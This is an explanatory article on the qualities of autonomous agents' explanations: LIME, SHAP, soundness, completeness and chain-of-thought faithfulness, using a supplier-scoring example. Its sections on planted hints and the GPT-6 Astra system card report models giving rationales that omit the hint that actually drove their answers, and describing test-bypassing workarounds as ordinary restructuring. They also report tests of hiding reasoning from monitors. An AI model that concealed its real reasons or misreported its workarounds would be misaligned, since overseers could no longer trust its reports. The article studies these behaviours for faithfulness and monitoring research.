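# What makes an autonomous agent's explanation good: constraints, context, causes and readers

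## Agents, explanations and the four proposed properties

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards goals with some independence. Many current agents run on large language models (LLMs). The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it stops. One run can contain dozens of actions. People who deal with the result, such as customers, managers or auditors, may want to know why the agent did what it did. Other software that works alongside the agent may need this information too. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for answering such questions. Its best-known methods explain single outputs of a model.

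*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) names four desirable properties of agents' explanations. The explanations should conform to the constraints the agent works under, capture the context that affected it, reflect which actions causally depended on which, and make sense to whoever receives them, human or digital. The paper is a manifesto from business process management, the discipline concerned with how organisations coordinate their work. In it, eighteen researchers set out a joint position on how organisations should govern agents, together with the open problems.

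### An agent that takes on suppliers

The manifesto's running example is a procurement process that brings in new suppliers. A buyer agent sends requests for quotations to suppliers that look suitable, evaluates the quotes and decides whom to contract with. Supplier agents, some human and some AI-based, then work to fulfil the bids they have won. Every agent runs the same loop of sensing, reasoning and acting. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) defines an agent almost identically, as software that can sense, decide and act. Unlike older automation, which follows a sequence of steps written out in full in advance, an agent picks its own steps within a frame (the rules, restrictions and regulations within which it may decide).

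Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *XABPs*, give a more concrete version of the evaluation step. Their evaluator is an LLM with instructions to score each proposal from 0 to 10 on price (30% of the total), timeline (25%), compliance (25%) and reputation (20%), and to explain itself when a case goes to escalation. A fictional applicant, GreenBox Logistics, offers software for $1.4 million, needs 14 months to deploy it, mentions no data-protection compliance or ISO certificates, and has lost a major contract over delays. Put the two examples together and one run of the buyer agent might go like this:

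1. It reads the manufacturing targets and picks three suppliers.
2. It sends each of them a request for a quotation.
3. It reads GreenBox's offer and searches the attachments for an ISO certificate, without success.
4. It looks into GreenBox's references and past contracts.
5. It scores GreenBox at 4.05, below the acceptance threshold of 5.0.
6. It passes the case to a human buyer.

GreenBox now asks why it fell short. In the terms Fettke and colleagues take from the philosophy of explanation, the low score is the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, and the answer is the *explanans*. Whoever gives the answer is the *explainer*, and GreenBox is the *explainee*. Here the explainer is the evaluating agent itself, as Calvanese and colleagues also envisage, but it could be a monitoring tool or a human supervisor. The explainee could also be another piece of software.

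Explanations draw on two kinds of record. An *event log* covers many runs of a process and lists events, each with at least a run identifier, an activity name and a time (for example, run 1041, "send request for quotation", 9.02 a.m.). A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one agent run, with its messages, tool calls, results and actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) also includes the agent's written reasoning and memory contents. The event log would show that most runs contain a reference check after a certificate search, but only the trajectory would show what the agent found when it searched GreenBox's attachments.

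### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

A feature attribution assigns each input of a model a share of the credit or blame for one output. LIME and SHAP are the usual examples, and Fettke and colleagues list both among their evaluator's tools.

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain one output, it makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. If the reputation score rises whenever a copy of GreenBox's application lacks the sentence about the lost contract, that sentence gets a large negative coefficient. LIME must be able to run the model repeatedly but doesn't need access to its internals. The explanation applies to inputs close to the original and may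 be wrong for others.

SHAP, "Shapley additive explanations", borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and some baseline output. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the output the model would give, on average, if it knew only the features in the subset $S$. The share of feature $i$ is then

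$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Feature $i$'s share is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The shares always sum to the output's difference from the baseline. For a plain weighted sum with a fixed baseline, each share is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so anyone can check GreenBox's case by hand. GreenBox scores 5 for price, 4 for timeline, 3 for compliance and 4 for reputation. Against a baseline supplier who scores 5 on everything, compliance contributes −0.50, timeline −0.25, reputation −0.20 and price 0. These sum to −0.95, the difference between GreenBox's total of 4.05 and the baseline's 5.0.

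### What a ranking of inputs leaves out

That is a decent answer to the question "why is this score low?" But GreenBox or an auditor may have other questions about the same run. Why did the agent look into past contracts at all? Would it have done so if it had found the certificate? Why did it pass the case to a person instead of simply writing to GreenBox for the missing papers? The four shares would be the same whatever the answers are, because they describe how one number came from four others and include none of the agent's actions.

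*From Features to Actions* (2026) states that with an agent, the question becomes why it took this action now, given the alternatives and the state it was in. That state includes memory, retrieved evidence, available tools and past observations, and much of it comes from the agent's own earlier steps. The failed certificate search in step 3, for example, is both an output of the run and an input to the score in step 5. An attribution for step 5 alone takes the failed search as given and does not explain it.

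One option is to give the explainer the whole run. Researchers who predict how business processes will turn out have done roughly this, by training a model on past runs from an event log and then applying LIME or SHAP to the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) objects that such work often puts each run into a table, in the form the prediction model takes, and ignores how the steps depend on each other in time and structure. For example, if a table has one column for "searched for certificate" and one for "checked past contracts", two runs that did these things in opposite orders produce the same row. They therefore get the same prediction and the same attribution, and no method that uses only that row can recover the order.

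Extra columns for position would repair that defect, but another would remain. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained model as a surrogate, a stand-in for the real process. The attribution therefore shows what moved the surrogate's prediction, not whether one step of the real process led to another. A model can predict well from a step that tends to come earlier, even if that step doesn't cause the later one.

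Feature attribution can still be useful for agents. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in systems of several LLM agents, proposes treating part of an agent's input, or a signal from another agent, as a "feature" and applying LIME or SHAP to individual decisions. The review adds that explaining a joint result also requires tracing which agent did what, which traditional single-model techniques do not directly address. Fettke and colleagues make a similar distinction among four questions an explanation can answer: why an AI component produced an output, why a particular run took the path it took, why the process has the structure it has, and why the system may behave as it does. LIME and SHAP help answer the question about the AI component, whereas asking why an agent did certain things in a certain order is a question about the run.

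### From four shortcomings to four properties

Fettke and colleagues list four limitations of current XAI techniques when applied to business processes that run autonomously. A year later, Calvanese and colleagues, a group that includes all six of the earlier authors, list four properties that explanations of agents should have, one for each limitation.

| Shortcoming of existing techniques (Fettke and colleagues) | Desirable property (Calvanese and colleagues) |
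|---|---|
| They cannot express the constraints of the process model | Explanations conform to the constraints and statements of the frame |
| They miss the rich contextual situations that affect process outcomes | Explanations capture the rich contextual information that affects agents' behaviour and decisions |
| They cannot reflect causal execution dependencies among activities in the process | Explanations reflect causal execution dependencies among the actions in agents' trajectories |
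| Their explanations are often nonsensical or not interpretable for human users | Explanations are interpretable to other agents, human or digital |

The translation slightly changes the original terms. Activities in a process become actions of an agent, and the process model becomes the frame. The last row changes most, because the shortcoming concerned people who could not make sense of an explanation, while the property also covers software that receives one. The complaint about human users is no evidence either way about software.

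Both lists are connected to Dagstuhl Seminar 25192, a meeting of AI and process management researchers held on 4–9 May 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar report, *AUTOBIZ* (De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), includes the four shortcomings in the explainability working group's chapter. The group's six members then published them as the workshop paper on explainable autonomous processes. The manifesto developed from this paper and those of the other groups.

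The list predates the seminar. Fahland and colleagues give the same four failings, in nearly the same words, in a paper whose journal version appeared in early 2025. They use these failings to motivate situation-aware explainability, an idea already present in *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (2022), the manifesto before this one. The requirement about causal dependencies goes back to work on causal process models such as *The WHY in Business Processes* (2023).

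Fettke and colleagues cite one work for each of the four shortcomings, and Fabiana Fournier and Lior Limonad of IBM Research co-authored all four. They also co-authored all five works that Calvanese and colleagues name as the source of their properties. The agreement between these papers therefore doesn't show that several groups arrived independently at the same four points. This doesn't count against the content of the list, and the other authors did put their names to it.

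The four points also don't come from experiments. Calvanese and colleagues write that they "postulate" them. They report no test in which explanations with one of the properties did better than explanations without it, and they call for empirical research to confirm or challenge the manifesto's assumptions. Fahland and colleagues did run a user study, but it measured how people perceived a set of generated explanations, and the paper states the four failings as background before describing the study. Calvanese and colleagues kept the list unchanged in the peer-reviewed version, which *Information Systems* published in April 2026.

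The reasoning also has a gap that only evidence can close. Even if LIME cannot express the rule that a second person must approve every contract, it doesn't follow that an explanation which respects the rule will help GreenBox or the auditor understand anything better, let alone that four such repairs add up to a good explanation.

### Properties are not qualities

Just before listing the four properties, Calvanese and colleagues name four qualities of explanations: soundness, accuracy, usefulness and interpretability. The qualities are easy to confuse with the properties, partly because interpretability appears in both lists. The manifesto words each property as an "ability" the explainer must have, whereas the qualities belong to the explanation it produces. For example, an explainer may be able to trace causal dependencies and still give a false account of a particular run.

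A sound explanation correctly describes how the behaviour came about, and an accurate one states facts that match the record. An interpretable explanation lets its recipient draw correct conclusions, and a useful one helps the recipient do what they needed it for. Calvanese and colleagues introduce these four properties with "e.g.", so they don't claim the set is complete.

The manifesto does not set out which property is supposed to secure which quality, but it makes one link explicit in its discussion of open challenges, where it states that an explainer has to separate actions that causally depend on each other from actions that merely follow one another to generate sound explanations. The name implies a second link, since interpretable explanations are those that other agents can interpret, and an explanation that nobody can interpret will hardly be useful.

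The remaining two properties, conforming to constraints and capturing context, need some interpretation. Conforming to constraints most plausibly serves soundness. If the purchasing system blocks every payment that lacks an approval, then an explanation that puts the payment before the approval cannot be true. Capturing context also seems to serve soundness, at least where the missing circumstance was the main cause. An account of the low score that omits a new company policy on hosting regions may consist of true statements and still give the wrong reason. Capturing context may serve usefulness too, because a supplier who knows about the policy knows what to change. The closest fit would be completeness, but that is not among the manifesto's four examples.

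None of the four properties is specifically about accuracy, and the GreenBox example happens to show why this matters. Fettke and colleagues print the explanation their evaluating agent generated. It is well organised and easy to follow, with a restated question, a justification for each score and a list of improvements. It also puts the contribution of compliance at −2.25 and predicts that adding the missing compliance would raise the total to 6.3. Neither figure is possible under the agent's own scoring rule. Compliance counts for a quarter of the total, so raising it from 3 to a perfect 10 adds 1.75 and brings GreenBox to 5.80. For the same reason, its contribution cannot be lower than −1.75, whichever baseline on the scale the agent uses.

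Fettke and colleagues use the example to illustrate the structure of an explanation, and they expect a dedicated tool to replace the LLM's scoring in more robust systems, so the slip does little harm to their argument. It does show that a wrong explanation can still give the supplier useful advice, because a compliance score of 7 would bring GreenBox to 5.05, above the threshold.

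## Sound, accurate, complete and merely plausible explanations

An explanation can be right in one respect and wrong in another, like the one GreenBox received, which had impossible figures but workable advice. A *sound* explanation correctly describes how the behaviour came about, a property many papers call "faithfulness" or "fidelity". An *accurate* explanation matches the record. A *complete* explanation leaves out nothing that made a difference to the behaviour.

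Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, took "sound" and "complete" from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove every truth. The paper treats both as matters of degree when applied to explanations. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the underlying system, and completeness is how much of that system the explanation covers. Covering the whole system suits people who want to learn how a product works in general. Someone asking about one run, such as GreenBox, doesn't need the rules that played no part in its case.

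### Five answers to one question

Suppose GreenBox asks only why its compliance score was 3. Suppose too that the agent had exactly three reasons: it found no ISO certificate, no reference to data-protection law and no hosting region. And suppose GreenBox did attach a certificate, as a scanned image that the agent's search tool could not read. GreenBox might receive any of these answers:

| Answer | Sound | Accurate | Complete |
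|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The agent found no ISO certificate, no reference to data-protection law and no hosting region." | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. "The agent found no ISO certificate." | yes | yes | no |
| 3. "The agent marked you down because your offer contains no ISO certificate, no reference to data-protection law and no hosting region." | yes | no | yes |
| 4. "Your price covers 12 months but deployment takes 14, and the agent marked you down for that." | no | yes | no |
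| 5. Answer 1, followed by "It also took off a point because your references come from mid-sized clients." | no | yes | yes |

Answer 3 reports the agent's reasons correctly but misdescribes the offer. GreenBox will protest that it sent a certificate, which may lead someone to the scanning problem. The error in Answer 4 is harder to catch because both durations do appear in the application. Only the claim that they mattered is false, and the application contains no evidence about that. Testing the claim requires finding out what the agent would have done if the durations had matched.

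*How people detect incomplete explanations* notes that people can always add to a causal explanation, yet they rate some explanations as more complete than others. It proposes that an explanation seems complete when the reader can fit it into a single mental model. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C should therefore seem more complete than an account in which A causes both B and C. If that is right, a reader's feeling of completeness depends partly on an explanation's structure and is a poor guide to what is missing. Answer 1 is complete enough for GreenBox's question, but not for an engineer who has to repair the search tool and would want to know why it found no certificate.

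### An experiment that varied the two separately

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and gave 17 people without a background in computer science paper explanations of its choices. The recommender searched about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and took artists from their listening histories. It then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, which sort songs by features such as tempo or loudness.

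To lower soundness, the researchers explained a stand-in for the 100 trees. At the medium level, this was one tree trained to imitate them, and at the lowest level, it was a tree that used a single feature. To lower completeness, they left out details such as ten of the fifteen similar listeners, the recommender's confidence in each song or the overview of the whole procedure. Of the four groups, one received explanations that were high on both dimensions, one received explanations that were medium on both, and two received explanations that were high on one dimension and low on the other.

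After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Their understanding was scored as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Participants given explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete took three of the top four places, and the highest score overall was 8.4. Those given highly complete explanations, whether sound or not, named more valid features on average than the others (5.5 against 4.3) and fewer invalid ones (4.6 against 6.3). Some of the worst scores came from participants whose explanations were highly sound but not complete. Participants given highly sound explanations voiced uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the rest.

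The paper concludes that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding. With four or five people in each group, this is only a lead for further research. The explanations with low soundness were also only mildly unsound. Even the single-feature tree was trained on the real recommender's predictions, so it picked out something that did help to separate one song from another. Nobody received an invented reason, so the result may support simplifying an explanation, but it gives no reason to trust one like answer 4.

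### Why people cannot vouch for soundness

The participants hardly distinguished soundness from completeness when they rated their explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) would not expect them to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. A text generator trained on explanations written by people can produce plausible explanations that are unfaithful, because it learns to write what a person would have written and nothing in its training ties the text to what the model did. Such explanations may be the worst kind, because people can mistake them for the model's reasoning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge makes this mistake with the explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

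Better user performance shows that an explanation is useful, but not that it is sound. A hypothetical system explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions than they would without them. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the answer.

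Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude tests that compare an explanation with the reasons a person considers correct, because a model can reach a wrong answer for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to include them.

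Fettke and colleagues make a similar distinction for business processes. Under technical quality they list fidelity, also called "faithfulness" or "soundness", and stability, which means that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Under user-centric quality they list usefulness and meaningfulness. A meaningful explanation is relevant to the recipient and the question. They also count factual accuracy and completeness among the objective measures. One of the open challenges they list is how to assess quality when both technical and user-centric quality matter.

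### Measuring soundness without asking people

The tests that Jacovi and Goldberg survey each rest on an assumption about what reasoning is. If the explanation is a small model, such as a list of rules, researchers can measure how often its decisions agree with the original model's. Many papers call this rate fidelity. It assumes that models which make the same decisions also reason the same way, but Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained models that mimic another model's decisions while yielding different explanations. Another test changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation stays the same as long as the decision does. This test can expose a bad explanation, but a researcher would have to try an enormous number of inputs to prove that an explanation is good.

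A third kind of test erases part of the input. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the input $x$, usually the probability of its answer, and let $R$ be the parts of the input that the explanation names. Two measures follow:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R)$$

The first is the drop in the output when the named parts are removed, and it should be large. The second is the drop when only the named parts remain, and it should be close to zero.

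The same idea applies to GreenBox's score. GreenBox totals 4.05, which is 0.95 below the baseline supplier that scores 5 on everything. Suppose an explanation of this shortfall names only compliance. Raising compliance from 3 to 5 brings the total to 4.55. Leaving compliance at 3 and raising everything else to 5 gives 4.50. Either way, compliance accounts for 0.50 of the 0.95, a little over half, so the explanation is sound but clearly incomplete.

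The two tests agree because the criteria in a weighted sum don't affect one another. Suppose the buyer also rejected every offer without a certificate, whatever its total. The missing certificate would then be sufficient for rejection, but supplying it would not get the offer accepted, because a total of 4.55 is still too low. Jacovi and Goldberg note that erasure tests assume contributions are independent, but they don't endorse that assumption.

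They also object to testing an explanation method until one counterexample turns up and then declaring the method unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always expose a difference. They would rather researchers establish how faithful a method is, for which tasks and kinds of input.

### The vendor explanation, figure by figure

The explanation that Fettke and colleagues print for GreenBox is mostly accurate. The application does lack any reference to ISO certificates or data-protection compliance, it leaves the hosting region open, and it mentions the contract that ended early. The total is also correct: 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 4.05. But there are problems with the figures that are supposed to show how the total was reached.

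| Claim | Printed figure | What the scoring rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Total after adding compliance | 6.3 | 5.80 at most |
| Compliance and timeline as a share of the gap | 87% | about 55%, measured from a perfect score |

The last row's total is 5.95 below a perfect score of 10. Compliance is 7 points short, which adds 1.75 to the gap at a weight of 0.25, and timeline is 6 points short, which adds 1.50 at the same weight. Together they account for 3.25 of the 5.95, or 55%. If the comparison were with the supplier who scores 5 on everything, they would account for 79% of the gap.

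The wrong figures are consistent with each other, since 4.05 plus the 2.25 points for compliance is exactly 6.3. A reader who checked one against the other would be reassured. The explanation also lists "causal-inference" and "SHAP-style" among the techniques used, but an LLM can name a method without running it, and a real SHAP calculation could not have produced the −2.25.

The advice still works, because a compliance score of 6.8 is just enough to reach the threshold, and the recommended steps (add the ISO certificate, specify the hosting region, shorten the timeline) all raise the score. Like the highlights in the thought experiment, the explanation is useful but unsound, though here its usefulness is limited. Suppose GreenBox takes 6.3 to be the total it would get with perfect compliance and decides to raise its compliance score from 3 to 6. That is three sevenths of the way to perfect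 compliance, so the printed figures imply a total of about 5.01, just enough to pass. Under the actual rule the total is 4.80, and GreenBox fails again.

Fettke and colleagues meant the example only to illustrate form, but readers can recompute its total because the weights are public. No such rule exists for the previous step, in which the LLM read the application and scored it 3 for compliance. The explanation gives three accurate reasons for the 3, but recomputing the total can't show whether the model actually based the score on them.

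### Planted hints

LLMs often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Before the technique became common, Jacovi and Goldberg advised researchers to treat any claim that a system is inherently interpretable as unproven until tested, and their advice applies well to chains of thought.

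To test whether an explanation leaves out a cause, researchers usually ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably made the difference, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. With GreenBox, a tester could add a line to the file saying that the purchasing manager prefers another supplier. If the scores fell whenever the line was there, but the explanations still cited only the missing certificate, they would be omitting a real cause.

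*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a foundational study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest an answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning did not mention the added text. Later work on reasoning models also found cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, though its answer demonstrably followed one.

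In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. The same paper reports much higher rates from Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than size did.

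These figures come from different models and methods, so they don't establish a trend from 2025 to 2026. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the rate depends on the classifier that decides whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. The tests also cover a narrow situation. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also uses planted hints, distinguishes faithfulness about hints from faithfulness in ordinary use, where earlier research found that reasoning is frequently unfaithful as well.

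Even a model whose explanations were perfectly sound would not name the hint in every run that ends in the hinted answer. Suppose the hint points to C, and a model picks C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, it accounts for 30 of the 50, and the model would have picked C anyway in the other 20. Sound explanations would name the hint as a reason in about 60% of the runs that end in C. A rate of a few per cent is far below that, but a rate of 50% might be close to the best possible.

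A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is first of all incomplete. It might set out real steps, each of which moved the model towards its answer, and omit one further influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every omission as a fabrication, but it doesn't cover reasoning that replaces the real reason with a different one, which is what answer 4 did to GreenBox.

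### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

The newest large set of results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes examples of both failures. The card accompanied the company's flagship model in September 2026. Its tests measure *monitorability*, which is whether a second model, the monitor, can infer how the first model behaved or what influenced it. In some tests, the evaluators plant a change, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the first model took or predict a property of the output that the evaluators can check. The monitor is given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

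The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that raises the alarm every time therefore gets zero.

Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning when judged by its chain of thought alone. The main cause was brevity, which left its explanations incomplete. Astra often wrote short chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of equal and greater length, most of the difference disappeared.

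The difference remained even in long chains in two test environments, one with health questions that included a patient's opinion and one involving destructive actions. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is the more serious failure, because the explanation has no gap for a reader to notice. A milder form appeared in coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI finds this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily with deliberate concealment.

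Astra's final answers cited the planted material more often than Sol's did, both on the health questions with a patient's opinion and on an encoded version of GPQA (a set of hard science questions). So on the same health questions, the reasoning had become less revealing but the answers more so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also reports that the thinking text and answers of open-weight reasoning models diverge. This matters for agents because GreenBox receives a final answer, and a test of the chain of thought doesn't show how far to trust that answer. A test of the answer doesn't show how far to trust the chain of thought either.

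OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short statement published with the model, acknowledges that monitorability has decreased. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the comparisons above, however, nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

### Reasoning that a task cannot do without

Many of these experiments use questions that the model could answer without writing any reasoning. The hint supplies the answer, so the model doesn't need the chain of thought to reach it. But a model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and when a harder problem exceeds that limit, the model has to put intermediate results in the text. The text then helps produce the answer, and a reader sees at least some of the real steps. A 2025 post on the subject by Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation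 that evaluates AI models, is titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

OpenAI's tests provide some evidence for this reply. Monitorability generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. In a more direct test, evaluators asked Astra to solve an unrelated mathematical problem during a software task without a monitor noticing. They chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve, so that it would need written reasoning. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that saw the whole run and looked for irrelevant mathematics detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that the model probably cannot hide complex reasoning that it needs to write out.

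In that test, the kind of thing to look for was known in advance, and the monitor had access to the actions as well as the reasoning. The result therefore shows that necessary reasoning leaves traces, but not that a reader would find the true explanation of an arbitrary decision among them. Some sentences in a long chain are also unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that when individual steps were corrupted, their influence on the answer vanished at 70–85% of the chain's length. It also reports that training which rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady, which makes sense if the reward doesn't depend on whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

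The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, and measured each problem by how long it takes a person. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's success rate fell to half on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. In another case, when Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, and answered correctly.

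Readers may not see the chain of thought, because developers often share only a summary of it. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. The institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than before.

For the buyer agent, the reply is strongest when the task has many steps, such as comparing several contracts clause by clause. It offers the least support for a brief judgement like the compliance score of 3, which a current model can produce without writing down any reasons. An auditor who wants to know whether the missing certificate mattered would learn more by giving the agent the same offer with a readable certificate attached.

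## Conforming to the constraints on the agent

Giving the agent a readable certificate would show whether the missing one lowered GreenBox's score, but not whether the agent had any choice about lowering it. A company policy might cap the compliance score of every supplier without a certificate, or the agent might have chosen the 3 by its own judgement. GreenBox could dispute the agent's judgement, but if a policy capped the score, it could do little except send the certificate. The first of the four properties, that explanations must conform to the agent's frame, concerns such policies.

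### Normative and operational frames

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of frame, using the example of an agent that handles student assignments. A *normative frame* states what the agent must, may or must not do, for example that it must reject every assignment submitted after the deadline. An *operational frame* specifies the steps to take. When the agent rejects an assignment, it retrieves the student's name and ID, records them in a database and emails the student about the rejection.

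A single prohibition could replace those three steps: the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email before or after updating the database. If someone asks why the email came last, "the instructions put it last" is a good answer under the operational frame, but under the prohibition the agent chose the order itself, so the explanation has to say why.

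Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. In it, $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ "eventually", $\mathsf{X}$ "at the next step" and $\mathsf{U}$ "until". The operational rule becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(\text{reject}\rightarrow\mathsf{X}(\text{retrieve}\wedge\mathsf{X}(\text{record}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{email}))\bigr)$$

In words, whenever the agent rejects an assignment, it retrieves the student's details at the next step, records them at the step after that and then sends the email.

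The prohibition fits better into a policy language such as AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), which Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use for agents that reason about rules:

$$\neg\text{permitted}(\text{delete}(a))\ \textbf{ if }\ \text{rejected}(a),\ \neg\text{informed}(a)$$

The agent may not delete assignment $a$ if it has rejected $a$ and has not informed the student. It is obliged to reject late work, which is written as $\text{obl}(\text{reject}(a))$ **if** $\text{late}(a)$.

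DECLARE, a process language built from predefined temporal constraints, could express the same order of events as "no deletion until the agent has informed the student". But Calvanese and colleagues note that people typically use DECLARE to constrain how a process runs, not to state obligations, prohibitions or permissions. The temporal constraint only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that don't, while the prohibition also implies that an agent who violates it has done something wrong.

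It also matters whether software enforces a rule. In another of the manifesto's examples, staff can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system. The system enforces rules such as approval by a second person, so staff cannot make an unapproved payment there. If the same rule appears only in an LLM agent's instructions, the agent can break it.

### What "conform" can mean

The phrase "conform to the framing constraints and statements" contains at least three demands, which the manifesto does not separate:

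- **Possibility:** the explanation must not appeal to behaviour that the process rules out.
- **Citation:** the explanation must cite the rules that shaped the agent's choice.
- **Disclosure:** the explanation must itself obey rules about what the agent may reveal.

Suppose GreenBox asks why the agent passed its case to a human buyer instead of requesting the certificate, and company rules forbid agents to reveal rival bids or, once bidding has closed, to ask a single supplier for further documents. The agent could answer, "Your score was below 5.0." This is true, describes a possible course of events and reveals nothing confidential, but it doesn't cite the rule that prevented the request. If the agent answered, "Bidding had closed, so I could not ask you for more documents, and a rival had already offered $1.1 million," it would cite that rule but break the rule against revealing rival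 bids. If the purchasing system issues contracts only after the buyer's decision, the answer "I would have asked you if you had already signed the contract" describes an impossible situation.

The first half of the second answer meets all three demands. That isn't always possible, because the rule that decided a case, such as a threshold for detecting fraud, may be confidential. Calvanese and colleagues warn that detailed explanations may leak sensitive data. The explainer can then say that it is withholding something, which leaves the explanation incomplete but sound. If it gives a harmless reason in place of the real one, the explanation is no longer sound.

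### Keeping impossible runs out of LIME

To produce an explanation, ordinary LIME first makes altered copies of the input, which may describe runs that could never happen. Amit, Fournier and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem on a simulated loan process and changed LIME to avoid it in *Model-informed LIME Extension for Business Process Explainability*.

In the simulation, applications for at least $1,000 go through a credit check, and smaller ones go through a risk assessment. Applications with a credit score below 700, or a risk score of 0.6 or more, go to a skilled employee, and the rest go to a novice. Skilled employees reject 95% of their cases, and novices reject 1%. One applicant with a credit score of 422 asks for about $1,025. The application goes to a skilled employee and is unsuccessful.

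LIME draws the values for its altered copies, or "neighbours", without regard to how they depend on each other. A neighbour of this application may therefore have a risk score as well as a credit score, although the process gives every application only one of the two. The extended method works as follows:

1. The researchers derive rules from the process diagram, such as "an application has either a credit score or a risk score".
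2. LIME generates its neighbours as usual, and the program exports them.
3. The program edits them. It first blanks every field that is blank in the original, in this case the risk score, and then corrects fields that contradict the rules. For example, a neighbour with a credit score of 750 gets a novice.
4. It deletes any neighbour that still breaks a rule. A neighbour that asks for $900 would need a risk score, but the program has already blanked it, so this neighbour goes.
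5. LIME receives the remaining neighbours and fits its linear model to them.

The researchers generated 5,000 neighbours for each of 200 test applications. With ordinary LIME, none of the neighbours satisfied all the rules. Editing alone raised the share that did by at least 40 percentage points, a statistically significant increase in all five random splits of the data. After the deletions, every remaining neighbour satisfied all the rules.

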